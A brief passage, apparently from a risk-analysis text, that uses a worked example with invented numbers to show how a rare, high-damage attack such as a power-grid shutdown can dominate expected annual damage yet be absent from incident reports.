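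In a rough calculation with invented numbers, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If one success in 1,000 instead does $10 billion of damage, for example by shutting down a power grid, the total rises to about $220 million. With 20 successes a year, such a case would occur about once in 50 years, so the incident reports might well contain none, and the estimate would depend on whether an expert had thought of it.
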